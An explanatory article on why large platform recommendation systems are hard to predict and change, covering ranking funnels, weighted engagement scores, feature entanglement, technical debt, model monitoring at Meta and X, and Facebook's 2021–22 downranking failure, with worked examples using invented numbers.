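# Why Large Recommendation Systems Are Hard to Change and Hard to Predict

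## How a large platform decides what to show

A recommendation system is the software a platform like Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or X uses to choose and order what each person sees, such as the posts in a feed, the videos suggested beside another video, or the next song. The term covers the learned models, hand-written rules, adjustable weights and the data that feed them.

Platforms hold far more content than anyone could look at, so they use recommendation systems. In early 2020, users were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to Chris Meserole's *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* (Brookings, around 2022). Even a feed limited to the accounts a person follows soon holds more than they can look at. Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites Instagram's report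 that its users saw just 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

The early methods were easy to follow. The first feeds showed the newest posts at the top. Around 2010 Facebook used EdgeRank, a short formula that combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and its age. Facebook's engineers set the values by hand. Every major platform now uses machine learning for most of this work, and their engineers often cannot predict what a change will do or explain afterwards why the system behaved as it did.

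### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user opens an app. The platform has about a second to find a few dozen posts among millions or billions.

A large platform relies mostly on models to decide what to show. A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer compares the model's output on recorded examples with what actually happened, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each input to a model is called a feature, such as how often a user has liked a particular author's posts.

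No platform has enough computing power to run its best model on every item, so engineers use a ranking funnel, a sequence of stages that cuts a huge pool of items down to the few on the screen. The stages that use the least computation per item come first and handle the most items.

The first stage, **retrieval**, picks hundreds or thousands of candidates. In 2023, Meta described how this works in Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for new things. Several sources run in parallel, and each chooses hundreds of items from billions. Some sources follow simple rules, such as choosing locally popular posts, and others use machine learning.

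The main learned source is a "two-tower" model, a pair of neural networks. One network takes in features of the user and the other takes in features of the item. Each produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that user or item. Training moves a user's embedding closer to the embeddings of items the user engaged with, and the system then retrieves items whose embeddings are near the user's. X measures nearness with a dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. If the user's embedding is (2, 1) and a post's is (1, 3), the dot product is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5, while a post at (0, 1) scores 1. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

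Meta computes the item embeddings once a day and stores them, which makes the search very fast. This design requires each network to take in only its own side's features, so neither can use facts about the pair, such as this user's history with this author. Meta notes that these are usually the most powerful features.

**Early ranking** narrows the candidates. Explore runs a light ranking model over thousands of them and passes the top 100 to a heavier model. Meta's engineers train the light model to predict which posts the heavy model would rank near the top, rather than which posts a user will like. If the light model underrates a good post, that post never reaches the heavy model, which would have rated it properly.

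**Late ranking** is the stage that uses the pair features. A ranking model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining post, such as clicking, liking, replying to or hiding it. In the documentation for its published code, X (2026) describes a ranking model adapted from its Grok-1 language model. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It takes in the user's recent likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of each of fifteen actions for each post. By August 2026 there were about sixty such predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, though this source should be used with some care because it is a developer's AI-assisted reading of the newer code.

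### The weighted score

A list of probabilities does not yet give an order. To get one, the platform multiplies each probability by a weight that it has chosen, and adds up the products:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{actions}} \text{weight} \times \text{predicted probability}$$

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) found this basic structure in all the major news and social media recommenders with public documentation, usually with extra terms for things like low-quality news. X kept the additive form when it rebuilt its system in 2026.

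Here is the sum for three posts, with invented numbers. A like has weight 1, a reply has weight 10, and hiding the post has weight −20.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(hide) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political argument | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.29 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.28 |
| Recipe | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.12 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.15 |

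The argument ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the reply weight is lowered from 10 to 8, the argument's score drops to 0.21 and the photo's to 0.26, so the photo ranks first. The same swap happens if the weights stay the same but a newly trained model estimates the chance of the user hiding the argument at 0.009 instead of 0.008, which lowers the argument's score to 0.27.

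The probabilities are forecasts about one viewer, not tallies of what other people have done. This trips people up. After X published its current weights in August 2026, a claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, that comes from dividing one weight by another, and the formula never counts reports or likes at all. (Past reports may still affect the forecasts through training.)

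User actions such as clicks and replies are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the platform or the user wants. A company may want people to be glad they came and to return next month, but, as Narayanan points out, it has no good way to connect a single choice of post to an outcome that distant. It uses clicks and replies instead because they arrive within seconds of each choice.

### Rules, display, logging, retraining

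Sorting by score alone tends to produce a dull feed, with, for example, eight posts in a row from one author, so hand-written rules adjust the order. On X, in the August 2026 code, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and later ones keep less. If the holiday photo above came from the same author as the political argument, its score would fall from 0.28 to 0.175, still just ahead of the recipe. Other rules remove spam and violent material. X selects 50 posts and shows 35, because some of the 50 will fail these last checks. The advertising software can then move posts again to keep advertisements from appearing next to unsuitable posts.

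Once the feed appears, the platform logs what the user does with it, including how long they pause on a post and what they scroll past. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, so most of the log records people not reacting. The log is also hard to interpret because people pay more attention to posts near the top, so a like on the first post may be partly due to its position.

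These records become the next training examples. In 2023, Meta could retrain Explore's ranking models every hour. Because the records contain reactions only to posts the system showed, the system's output shapes the data it next learns from. This cycle is called a feedback loop.

Engineers keep changing all of this while it runs. They usually begin with an offline metric, a measure of model quality that they compute on logged data without showing users anything. If the result looks good, they run an A/B test, which gives the changed system to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who stay on the old one. According to Meta's 2023 account, Explore had "literally hundreds" of tunable parameters, including the weights in the score and the number of items to take from each source. Engineers adjust these settings separately from the parameters that a model learns in training. Meta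 hands part of the tuning to an automatic search procedure. Engineers name the settings to vary, the metric to raise and the metrics that must not fall. The procedure then tries combinations on live traffic, sometimes for more than a month, and can find good settings without anyone learning why they are good.

### Opaque to whom?

People call these systems black boxes and mean at least three different things by it.

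Users see the feed but not the scores behind it. A person whose posts reach few readers cannot tell whether the platform has demoted the posts, because reach varies widely even without demotion. In August 2026, X began piloting a page where some account holders can look up the labels that limit their visibility, as Business Standard reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

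They are opaque to outside researchers, for whom the obstacle is mostly secrecy. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's promise of March 2023 that open code would let any interested person work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably be shown. The code that Twitter, as X then was, released that spring lacked the trained model's parameters and the data, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. X's second release, in January 2026, left out even the score weights, which the first had included. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget, for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), that nobody could do real auditing work with it. (An audit is a systematic test of a system's behaviour, or an inspection of its code, data and records,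 against a stated question.)

X has since filled some of the gaps. In May 2026 it added a small trained model that outsiders can run, and in August it published the weights and much more code, but it withheld the Grok-based systems that predict rule violations. Such disclosures go out of date quickly because platforms adjust their weights often. Twitter had already revised its 2023 figures by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*.

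These systems are also opaque to the engineers who build them. Disclosure rules cannot help these engineers, who already have the code, weights and logs and are allowed to run experiments. What follows is mainly about the engineers' difficulty in understanding the systems.

Engineers may be unable to predict what a change to a recommendation system will do, or to explain something that has already happened, and being able to do one doesn't mean they can do the other. An A/B test can establish that a new version raises replies by 1% without showing why. An engineer might also trace a post's place in someone's feed to a high predicted chance of a reply, but still be unable to say what doubling the weight on replies would do over a year, since people would be writing different posts by then.

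Narayanan gives an example of Facebook failing to predict the effects of a change. In 2018 it rebuilt its score around "meaningful social interactions" to favour friends and family, and by 2019 it had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. To show why effects are also hard to explain, he imagines a user who enjoys an app for six months and then quits because it has done them no lasting good. The company has made countless changes in that time, and without a test that ran throughout, it cannot tell which of them, if any, drove the user away.

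### How opaque are they really?

Narayanan's essay sets out to show that social media algorithms are simple to understand, and he thinks "black box" is mostly the wrong description of them. He argues that anyone can learn what they optimise and what data they use, just as people understand cars without seeing the manufacturer's drawings. Thorburn and colleagues also find nothing mysterious in the basic operation. Narayanan thinks the hard part is understanding what happens when millions of people react to the algorithm and to one another. He compares this to road traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down. He writes that researchers are not close to fully explaining such effects and that engineers have very little control over them.

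Some people who have built recommenders call them practically transparent compared with a large language model, because engineers pick the input signals by hand, feed them to a fairly small network of a familiar kind, and A/B test every adjustment. That seems fair for the ranking model and its features in systems built this way.

Meserole, who looks at the trained parameters, disagrees. The model behind Facebook's news feed had 12 trillion parameters when he wrote, against 175 billion in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He concludes that nobody can reliably identify why such a system made a particular recommendation. The comparison slightly overstates his case, because models of this type keep most of their parameters in tables of embeddings and use only a small fraction of those for a single request. But his conclusion does not depend on the exact count. An engineer who knows that a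 score is a weighted sum still does not know why the model put P(reply) at 0.04. Reading the parameters does not answer that question either, which is why there is a need for interpretability, the set of methods for finding out what a learned model computes and why it gave a particular output.

In much of this disagreement, the two sides are describing different things. Narayanan is right about the formula, which fits on one line, and he concedes much of what worries the engineers when he discusses societal effects. The engineers' public statements are cautious. Meta ended its 2023 account of Explore by warning that growing complexity would bring new problems with maintenance and feedback loops, but it did not say that its staff cannot understand the system.

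The argument from hand-picked inputs has weakened since then, at least at X. The company says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from its feed, and that the transformer now learns what is relevant from each user's history. X presents this as a simplification because it has fewer data pipelines to maintain. Thickstun thinks decisions are moving out of the understanding "of even the internal engineers", although he is judging from outside the company. Both may be right, since X's engineers can have less code to maintain while more of each decision happens inside a network they cannot read.

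## Why changing one input changes the whole model

An engineer working on ordinary software can usually change one part without affecting the rest. For example, they can speed up a function that returns a post's age, and the rest of the program will behave as before as long as the function still returns the right age. Engineers can't count on this with learned models. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) explained why in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on their experience at Google.

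Technical debt is the future maintenance work that past shortcuts create. Machine learning systems accumulate the usual kinds, such as untidy code and missing tests, and also kinds of their own. These are harder to find because they lie in the connections between components, so reading any one piece of code will not reveal them. The most basic is entanglement, which means that changing one input to a learned model changes how the model uses all the others. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle also applies to the learning settings, the choice of training data and nearly anything else an engineer might adjust.

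### Removing one feature

A model with only two features is enough to show this (the numbers are invented). The model forecasts whether a user will like a post. The first feature, L, is 1 if the user has liked this author's posts before and 0 otherwise. The second, V, is 1 if the user has visited the author's profile in the past month. The two tend to go together. Of 1,000 training examples, 400 have both, 400 have neither, 100 have only L and 100 have only V. Training produces this model, which happens to match the real like rate in all four groups:

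$$P(\text{like}) = 0.02 + 0.10\,L + 0.10\,V$$

Now the team that records profile visits stops doing so, and the ranking team retrains the model on L alone. Of the 500 examples with past likes, 80% also had a profile visit, so their average like rate is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.20. For the 500 without past likes it is 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.04. The best model using L alone is therefore:

$$P(\text{like}) = 0.04 + 0.16\,L$$

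| Liked author before | Visited profile | Examples | Forecast before | Forecast after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| No | No | 400 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Removing profile visits raised the weight on past likes from 0.10 to 0.16, although nothing about past likes had changed. The new weight includes part of the effect of profile visits. In a linear model, it equals the old weight plus the removed feature's weight times *b*, where *b* measures how strongly the removed feature is associated with the remaining one. Here, 80% of users with past likes had visited the profile, against 20% of the others, so *b* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the new weight is 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.16.

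Every forecast changed. The two middle groups used to have the same forecast, and now one is five times the other, so posts from authors whom a user visits but has never liked will rank lower in the feed. Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing average forecasts with average outcomes as a simple check, but it would miss this problem because the average forecast is still 0.12, the same as the real like rate. They also recommend making the comparison separately for different groups of examples. Splitting by profile visits would reveal the problem, but the company has just stopped recording them.

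If two features are completely uncorrelated, *b* is zero and removing one leaves the other's weight unchanged. The paper's claim that "No inputs are ever really independent" is a judgement from experience, with no measurements to back it. Taken literally, it is a bit too strong, since many changes will have effects too small to detect, but engineers can't tell in advance which ones. Real ranking models are not linear and have far more than two features, so no short formula gives the new forecasts, and engineers have to retrain the model to see them.

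Entanglement can also cause trouble when nobody removes a feature. Suppose a redesign of the app makes it easy to open a profile by accident. V is now 1 for many users who have no interest in the author, and the model adds 0.10 to each of their forecasts. The next retraining lowers the weight on V and raises the weight on L. When two features are correlated but only one has much to do with the outcome, training often splits the weight between them or puts it on the wrong one, and the mistake is hard to see until the correlation changes.

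Fitting each feature separately would make the forecasts less accurate. In the example, each feature would get a weight of 0.16. Adding the two effects to the average rate would then forecast 0.28 for users with both features, whose real rate is 0.22, and −0.04 for users with neither, which isn't a possible probability. The original model was accurate because training set both weights together, which is also why each weight has to change when the other feature is removed.

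Another option is to train separate models and average their forecasts. This works well when the models make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. But the result then depends on how correlated the models' errors are, so improving one model can make the average worse. Suppose two models each have an average squared error of 4, and their errors are uncorrelated. Their average has an error of 2. If one team reduces its model's error to 3, but the two models' errors now have a correlation of 0.8, the error of the average rises to about 3.1.

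### Models that feed other models

The problems described so far affect only one model or one average. On a large platform, models also use other models' outputs as inputs, so a change can spread far beyond the model where it was made.

Suppose the main feed's model predicts a 0.04 chance that a long video gets a like, when the real rate is 0.06. A team building a separate video tab wants better forecasts but lacks the resources to train a whole new model, so it trains a small one that takes the feed model's forecast and learns to add 0.02. Later, the feed team fixes the original error. The feed model now predicts 0.06, but the video tab still adds 0.02, so its forecasts are too high until someone retrains the correction. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. If teams stack several corrections, improving any single model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues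 advise giving the original model features that distinguish the feed from the video tab, or training a separate model despite the extra resources it takes.

In that example, the video team knows whose model it depends on and could ask for a warning. The feed model may also have undeclared consumers, systems that use its output without its owners' knowledge. A notifications team might find the feed's reply forecasts in a log and send an alert whenever one exceeds 0.05. If the ranking team then launches a more accurate model whose forecasts are generally lower, users get fewer alerts, and the ranking team has no reason to connect the drop to its launch. The paper recommends restricting access to outputs, because engineers with a deadline will use the most convenient signal.

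A ranking model uses signals that other teams own, and these can change. For example, another team might improve the classifier that labels each video by topic, which moves home workouts from "sport" to "health". The new labels may be better, but the ranking model learned its weights from the old ones, so its predictions for those videos can get worse. One defence is to keep a frozen copy of the old labels until the ranking team has tested the new ones, but that copy goes out of date, and someone has to maintain both versions.

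Other features contribute almost nothing and can still do harm. Sculley and colleagues describe a shop that changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and the new numbers in the model. The same could happen with video categories. New videos get only the new code, while the model still uses the old code for some older videos. If someone later deletes the program that fills in the old codes, the forecasts for those older videos shift. Underused features like this build up when a newer feature makes an old one redundant and nobody checks, or when a team in a hurry adds a batch of features because they help as a group. Engineers can find them by retraining the model without each feature in turn and checking whether accuracy drops.

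### Old experiments and settings

Engineers often run an A/B test by adding a branch to the production code. Each branch is easy to add, and many stay in the code after the experiment ends. Twenty leftover on/off switches have more than a million possible combinations, too many for anyone to test. An abandoned branch that doubled the score of live videos could start running again years later because an unrelated change turned its switch on. As an extreme example, the paper cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that it says lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code ran unexpectedly.

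A model's settings can cause as much trouble as its code. They specify, among other things, which features the model uses, which days of data it learns from and how training runs. In a mature system they can take up far more lines than the program itself. Sculley and colleagues give examples of what engineers have to remember: one feature has wrong values for a few days in September, another doesn't exist before October, and a third is missing from the live system and needs a substitute. If an engineer trains a ranking model on the past month and forgets to leave out the bad days, the model learns partly from wrong values and no error message appears. The researchers call this configuration debt. They want engineers to review settings as carefully as code, and to have software check basic facts such as the number of features in use.

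### Thousands of features, changing every month

*Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of features in three of the recommendation models that Meta used most. The counts in the table combine the two main types of feature, single numbers and lists (of page IDs, for example).

| Model | Features stored in its dataset | Features one version read | Share read |
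| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM1 | 13,878 | 1,519 | 11% |
| RM2 | 14,413 | 1,419 | 10% |
| RM3 | 5,895 | 546 | 9% |

Many of the stored values are missing. In RM1's dataset, the average feature has a value in only 45% of examples.

The set of features also changes quickly. Over six months, engineers proposed 14,614 new features for RM1. Six months later, 1,650 of these were active in the production model, 883 were in serious trials and 1,933 had been dropped. The other 10,148 remained at an early stage, where engineers could add them to small test runs but the platform didn't routinely log them. The new active features outnumber all the features that the version in the table read. This suggests that little of the model's input stayed the same for long, but it doesn't prove that Meta replaced the whole set, because the two counts may describe different versions. Zhao and colleagues report that,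 in general, hundreds of features are added and retired each month.

Meta didn't clean up old features more aggressively because engineers need them for experiments. The company chose to "heavily err on the side of keeping features" even though storage costs money. Its systems also kept recording retired features.

Given these numbers, following the paper's advice about underused features seems to require a lot of computation. Testing RM1 without each of its 1,519 features means retraining it 1,519 times. Correlated features add more tests, because removing either of two near-duplicates does no harm while removing both might, and RM1 has about 1.15 million pairs of features. Engineers can use small training runs for much of this work, but the largest runs could take more than ten days each.

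The counts describe Meta around 2021. On its current page, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (updated June 2026), Meta still warns that the models and their input signals "change frequently", but gives no numbers. Meta's more recent technical work concentrates on a different kind of input, the user's raw history of actions. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that these histories have grown from tens of events to tens of thousands, and that the field is heading past 100,000.

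Feeding in the raw history can replace many hand-built features, as X says it has done, but this probably moves the entanglement into the history itself. Changing what counts as an event, or how the app records a pause, alters the input the model depends on most. Such a change can also affect several models at once if they share a training dataset, which Guo and colleagues describe as standard practice for a product's retrieval, early ranking and late ranking models.

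### Finding out where the data goes

Before engineers can check what a change to some data will do, they need to know which systems use that data. In 2022 it became public that some of Facebook's engineers thought the company didn't know this well enough.

*Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022), an article on the news site Vice, described an internal document that privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising side had written the year before. The engineers wrote that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, and so could not confidently promise regulators that it would keep a given kind of data away from a given use. They compared the situation to pouring a bottle of ink into a lake and then trying to get the ink back into the bottle.

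Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that the document left out its extensive processes and controls and did not prove that the company was breaking privacy law. Its representatives also acknowledged to Vice that Facebook did not yet have technical control over every piece of data, although it had some tools, such as a marker that travels with data when a user opts out of its use for advertising.

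In a lawsuit, a court-appointed expert asked what personal data some 55 Facebook subsystems might hold. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, testified that he didn't believe any single person could answer, and that even a team would need significant effort (The Intercept, 2022). A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider it was unsurprising that individual engineers wouldn't know. That seems fair, but it means an engineer who changes a dataset can't simply ask a colleague what depends on it.

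Meta has since built extensive infrastructure to enforce rules about how its programs use data. Its engineers used to write separate checks at each place where a program used restricted data, but this method broke down once a rule had to cover dozens of systems (Meta, 2024). Fitting the replacement into those systems took years, and carrying out a single complicated rule could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a conference talk, describes early versions that didn't work.

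The first part of the new machinery traces data lineage, the path that data takes from where a company collects it to everywhere it ends up. Before it could start, Meta had to make an inventory of millions of datasets, models and other assets, which took several years. Meta (2025) described the tracing with the example of a user's religion on Facebook Dating:

1. One tool analyses the code to see where the value could go. It raises some false alarms, because some of that code never runs.
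2. A second tool samples live requests and compares what went in with what came out. If "Atheist" goes in and "Atheist" appears in a log, the tool records a high-confidence link. If a list of two religions goes in and the number 2 comes out, nothing matches, so the link gets low confidence and a person has to review it.
3. Other tools read the database queries that copy data between tables, and the settings files that list which datasets and features each model trains on.

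The result is a map from the box on the user's profile to the model that ranks possible dates. The second part, called Policy Zones, enforces rules along that map. An engineer puts a label on a dataset, and the software blocks any job that would copy the data somewhere with weaker restrictions. According to Meta (2025), Policy Zones was checking tens of millions of data flows a day by July 2025, and the labels carried over to models trained on the data. Because a new label can stop live systems from working, engineers first simulate its effects. They also have to watch for "label creep", where a job that uses only a little restricted data makes all of its output restricted. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) covers the library that connects data-processing programs to these checks.

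All of this is Meta's own account, and it gives no figure for how much of the company's data the map covers. The map does address the problem of undeclared consumers for data inside it, but engineers can't use it to predict how a model will behave after a change. In the two-feature example, a perfect map would show that profile visits feed the like model, but not that removing them raises the weight on past likes to 0.16. Cutting a link on the map also doesn't remove all of the data's influence, since past likes partly replaced profile visits as a predictor. Similarly, a model that loses access to users' religion might recover some of that information from the pages they follow.

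### What the usual remedies can do

Most of the remedies software engineers use for ordinary technical debt also help with recommendation systems. Dividing a system into modules with clear owners makes it easier to find out who depends on what. Using frozen copies of signals protects a model from unexpected updates. Automatic tests are valuable because they can catch common faults, such as missing values, broken logs and mismatches between training data and live data. Guo and colleagues, for instance, check that the user history they rebuild for training matches the history the live system had when it made its prediction.

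But a module protects the rest of a program only if someone can state what it is supposed to return. That is possible for a function that returns a post's age, but nobody can write down the right probability that a particular user will like a particular post, which is why the platform uses a learned model. Tests can confirm that the forecast is a number between 0 and 1 and that forecasts are correct on average, and the retrained model in the example passes both.

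Deleting code that never runs is safe and makes later changes easier, but deleting a feature changes the model's inputs. Deleting a feature can still be the right decision, since it leaves one less thing to break. The team has to treat it like any other change to the model, by retraining, comparing forecasts group by group and running an A/B test.

Research since 2015 has organised these problems better than it has solved them. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies, identifies 31 types of debt, and gives 34 guidelines for dealing with the safety and security risks. It concludes that many of these debts stay hidden and spread through tightly connected pipelines, much as the Google engineers had argued in 2015. It also covers a 2024 survey of 53 practitioners by Recupito and colleagues, and describes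 the remedies reported there as mostly ad hoc and manual. Counting types of debt doesn't show how often each one causes a failure or how much harm it does, and a platform would need to know both to decide which of its thousands of features to clean up first.

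## How hundreds of models and many teams hide faults

Entanglement makes changing even one model risky, and Instagram runs more than a thousand. In a May 2025 engineering article, Meta acknowledged that the team running Instagram's machine-learning infrastructure had been unable to keep up with them. Product teams kept their own lists of the models they ran, or no list at all, and some ranking faults "went unnoticed".

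### Where a thousand models come from

Instagram ranks the posts in its feed and the comments under them, picks out the notifications a user is likely to find important, and suggests people to tag. Engineers call each of these places a surface. A surface can have its own ranking funnel, with different models for retrieval, early ranking and late ranking. At each stage, engineers also test alternatives on a share of real users. Even a test that only changes the weight on one prediction can add to the number of models running.

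In an invented example, a system with 30 surfaces and three stages per surface would need 90 models. If ten experimental versions ran beside each model, the total would be 990, of which 900 would be experiments.

An engineer who wants to explain one strange feed first has to find out which versions produced it. With eleven versions at each of three stages, and users assigned independently at each stage, a single surface has 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible combinations. Some faults may appear only when a user is in two particular experiments at once. If each experiment gets 1% of users, such a fault reaches one user in 10,000, which is probably too few to noticeably change any average the company watches.

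### Keeping track of them

The missing inventory caused the most trouble when something broke. If a failing model was an experiment on a few users, the engineer on call could end the experiment and return those users to the main version, which Meta calls the baseline. If the baseline itself was failing, the engineer couldn't simply switch it off. The engineer often didn't know which kind of model was failing and had to ask its owner, who might not be available.

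Meta responded with a model registry, a central record of every production model's purpose and importance. Each model has a readable type name. In "ig_stories_tray_mtml", for example, "ig" stands for Instagram, "stories" and "tray" identify the surface, and "mtml" means that the model predicts several actions at once, as late-stage ranking models commonly do. Each model also has a tier from 0 to 4, based on the worst incident that its failure could cause. Teams can no longer promote their own models to a high tier, but must show that the model contributes to important business metrics and keep someone on call day and night. This seems a sensible way to ration engineers' attention, although a model that matters little to the business but a lot to a small group of users could wait a long time for attention.

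Launching a model was also slow. To find out how much traffic a new model could handle, engineers copied the whole service, sent it duplicates of real requests, and raised the load until they found its limit. This could take two days. If the new model needed 500 copies of its software and the company didn't have room to run them alongside the old ones, engineers moved about a fifth of the traffic to the new model, shut down a fifth of the old service, and repeated this until they had moved everything. Each team then had to set up new alarms, and when a team forgot, the old model's alarms went off for no reason.

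Software now replays recorded traffic to find how much a model can handle, estimates the computing capacity it needs, moves the traffic and updates the registry. Meta reports that launches rose from a few a week to more than ten, that each launch takes engineers over two days less, and that far fewer launches cause incidents. Meta also gave each team its own quota of computing capacity, so managers no longer rank launches across the whole organisation.

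All this makes launches safer for the servers, because the load tests measure whether a model can cope with the traffic, but it probably makes the feed harder to explain. With more than ten launches a week, or over 500 a year, several of that week's launches could be responsible when a metric drops.

### Measuring a model's health

A ranking model can make bad recommendations even when it answers every request on time, so the response-time checks that engineers can use for most software can miss its faults. Meta gives the example of a golf fan with no interest in cooking who gets cooking videos. Teams had no common way to detect such errors, so Meta adopted two measures from its earlier work on advertising.

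The first is **calibration**, which compares the number of actions a model predicted with the number that happened:

$$\text{calibration} = \frac{\text{average predicted probability}}{\text{observed rate}}$$

If a model's forecasts for 1,000 posts add up to 60 likes and users give 50, its calibration is 60/50 = 1.2 instead of the ideal 1, so it predicts 20% too many likes.

Calibration can be perfect in a useless model. If users like 20% of posts, a model that predicts 0.20 for every post has a calibration of exactly 1, but it cannot tell a good post from a bad one. The second measure, **normalized entropy** (NE), tests for that:

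$$\text{NE} = \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]}{-\left[\bar{y}\ln \bar{y} + (1-\bar{y})\ln(1-\bar{y})\right]}$$

Here *N* is the number of posts shown, *pᵢ* is the forecast probability that the user will act on post *i*, *yᵢ* is 1 if the user acted on it and 0 otherwise, and *ȳ* is the share of posts that users acted on. The numerator is the average log loss, a penalty that is small when a forecast was close to what happened and large when it was confident and wrong. The denominator is the penalty for predicting the average rate every time. A lower score is better, and a score of 1 means the model does no better than that baseline.

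Suppose the platform shows 100 posts and users like 20 of them. Twelve of the likes fall among 20 posts by close friends, and the other eight are spread over the remaining 80 posts. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Forecast for friends' posts | Forecast for the rest | Calibration | NE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.81 |

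Model B has an average log loss of 0.395, and always predicting 0.20 would give a log loss of 0.500, so B's NE is 0.395/0.500 = 0.79. Model C ranks the posts in the same order as B and has almost as good an NE, but it predicts 20% too many likes. If a model overpredicts likes but predicts replies accurately, likes count for more in the weighted score than the platform intended.

NE can also detect faults that calibration misses. In the earlier two-feature example, removing profile visits left calibration at 1 but would have raised NE from 0.88 to 0.91. That is a big change by the standards of Meta's advertising engineers, who treat a difference of 0.05% as significant.

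### What the stability rule misses

For each prediction, Meta's engineers set one range for calibration and another for NE, based on how the two measures behave when the prediction is healthy. A model counts as stable only if every prediction is within both ranges. If the calibration range is 0.9 to 1.1 for every prediction, a model with calibration of 1.02 for likes, 0.97 for comments and 1.35 for follows counts as unstable because follows is out of range.

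Such a rule is more likely to raise false alarms in a model with many predictions. If each prediction strays out of range by chance 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, a model with about sixty predictions, like X's, will look unstable about 6% of the time. Engineers can widen the ranges, but they may then miss a small or gradual decline. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers from different companies, including people who worked on advertising and recommendations. Interviewees described "alert fatigue" from too many alarms, and the bad habits the paper lists include muting alerts and waiting for a problem to go away.

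Meta says teams have used the new measures to find hidden faults and fix them faster. It doesn't say how many faults, but the claim is plausible because some teams previously had no consistent measure.

These measures can still miss faults. In the calibration, overestimates for one group of users can cancel underestimates for another. Both measures also depend on what users did with the posts they saw, so they give no direct information about good posts that the model ranked too low for anyone to see.

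A perfectly accurate model can still help produce a harmful feed. Suppose a user finds it hard to look away from videos of fights. A model that correctly predicts this will have excellent calibration and NE, and the weighted score may put fights at the top of the feed. The stability rule checks only the predictions, not the weights, the hand-written rules that are supposed to hold some posts back, or whether the user is glad to have seen the result.

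### Facebook's downranking failure

Facebook applies one of its main safeguards, downranking (or demotion), on top of its models' predictions. Downranking lowers a post's position without deleting it. Facebook uses it on posts that come close to breaking its rules and on posts that its software has flagged as possible violations but that still need review. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg explained that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. An accurate ranking model will therefore tend to score borderline posts highly, and they will spread if the demotion fails.

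In March 2022 an internal report on such a failure reached the press. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), the fault entered the system in 2019 and had no noticeable effect for about two years. In October 2021, engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook was supposed to demote posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly marked as spreading misinformation. Instead, views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

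The engineers could not find the cause of the surge, which died down after a few weeks and then came back several times. They fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after first noticing it. The investigation found that the system had also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media during this period. Facebook classed the failure as a level-one incident, the second-highest level on its scale.

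The report called it a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Joe Osborne, a Meta spokesman, confirmed the incident but said it was much smaller. He said the company had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary rises in internal metrics. He blamed a software bug that, he said, had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics and didn't affect posts that broke the rules badly enough to be deleted. He added on Twitter that only a "very small" number of posts are eligible for downranking. Carpenter (2022) pointed out in the Fortune article *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* that Osborne gave no data to support this.

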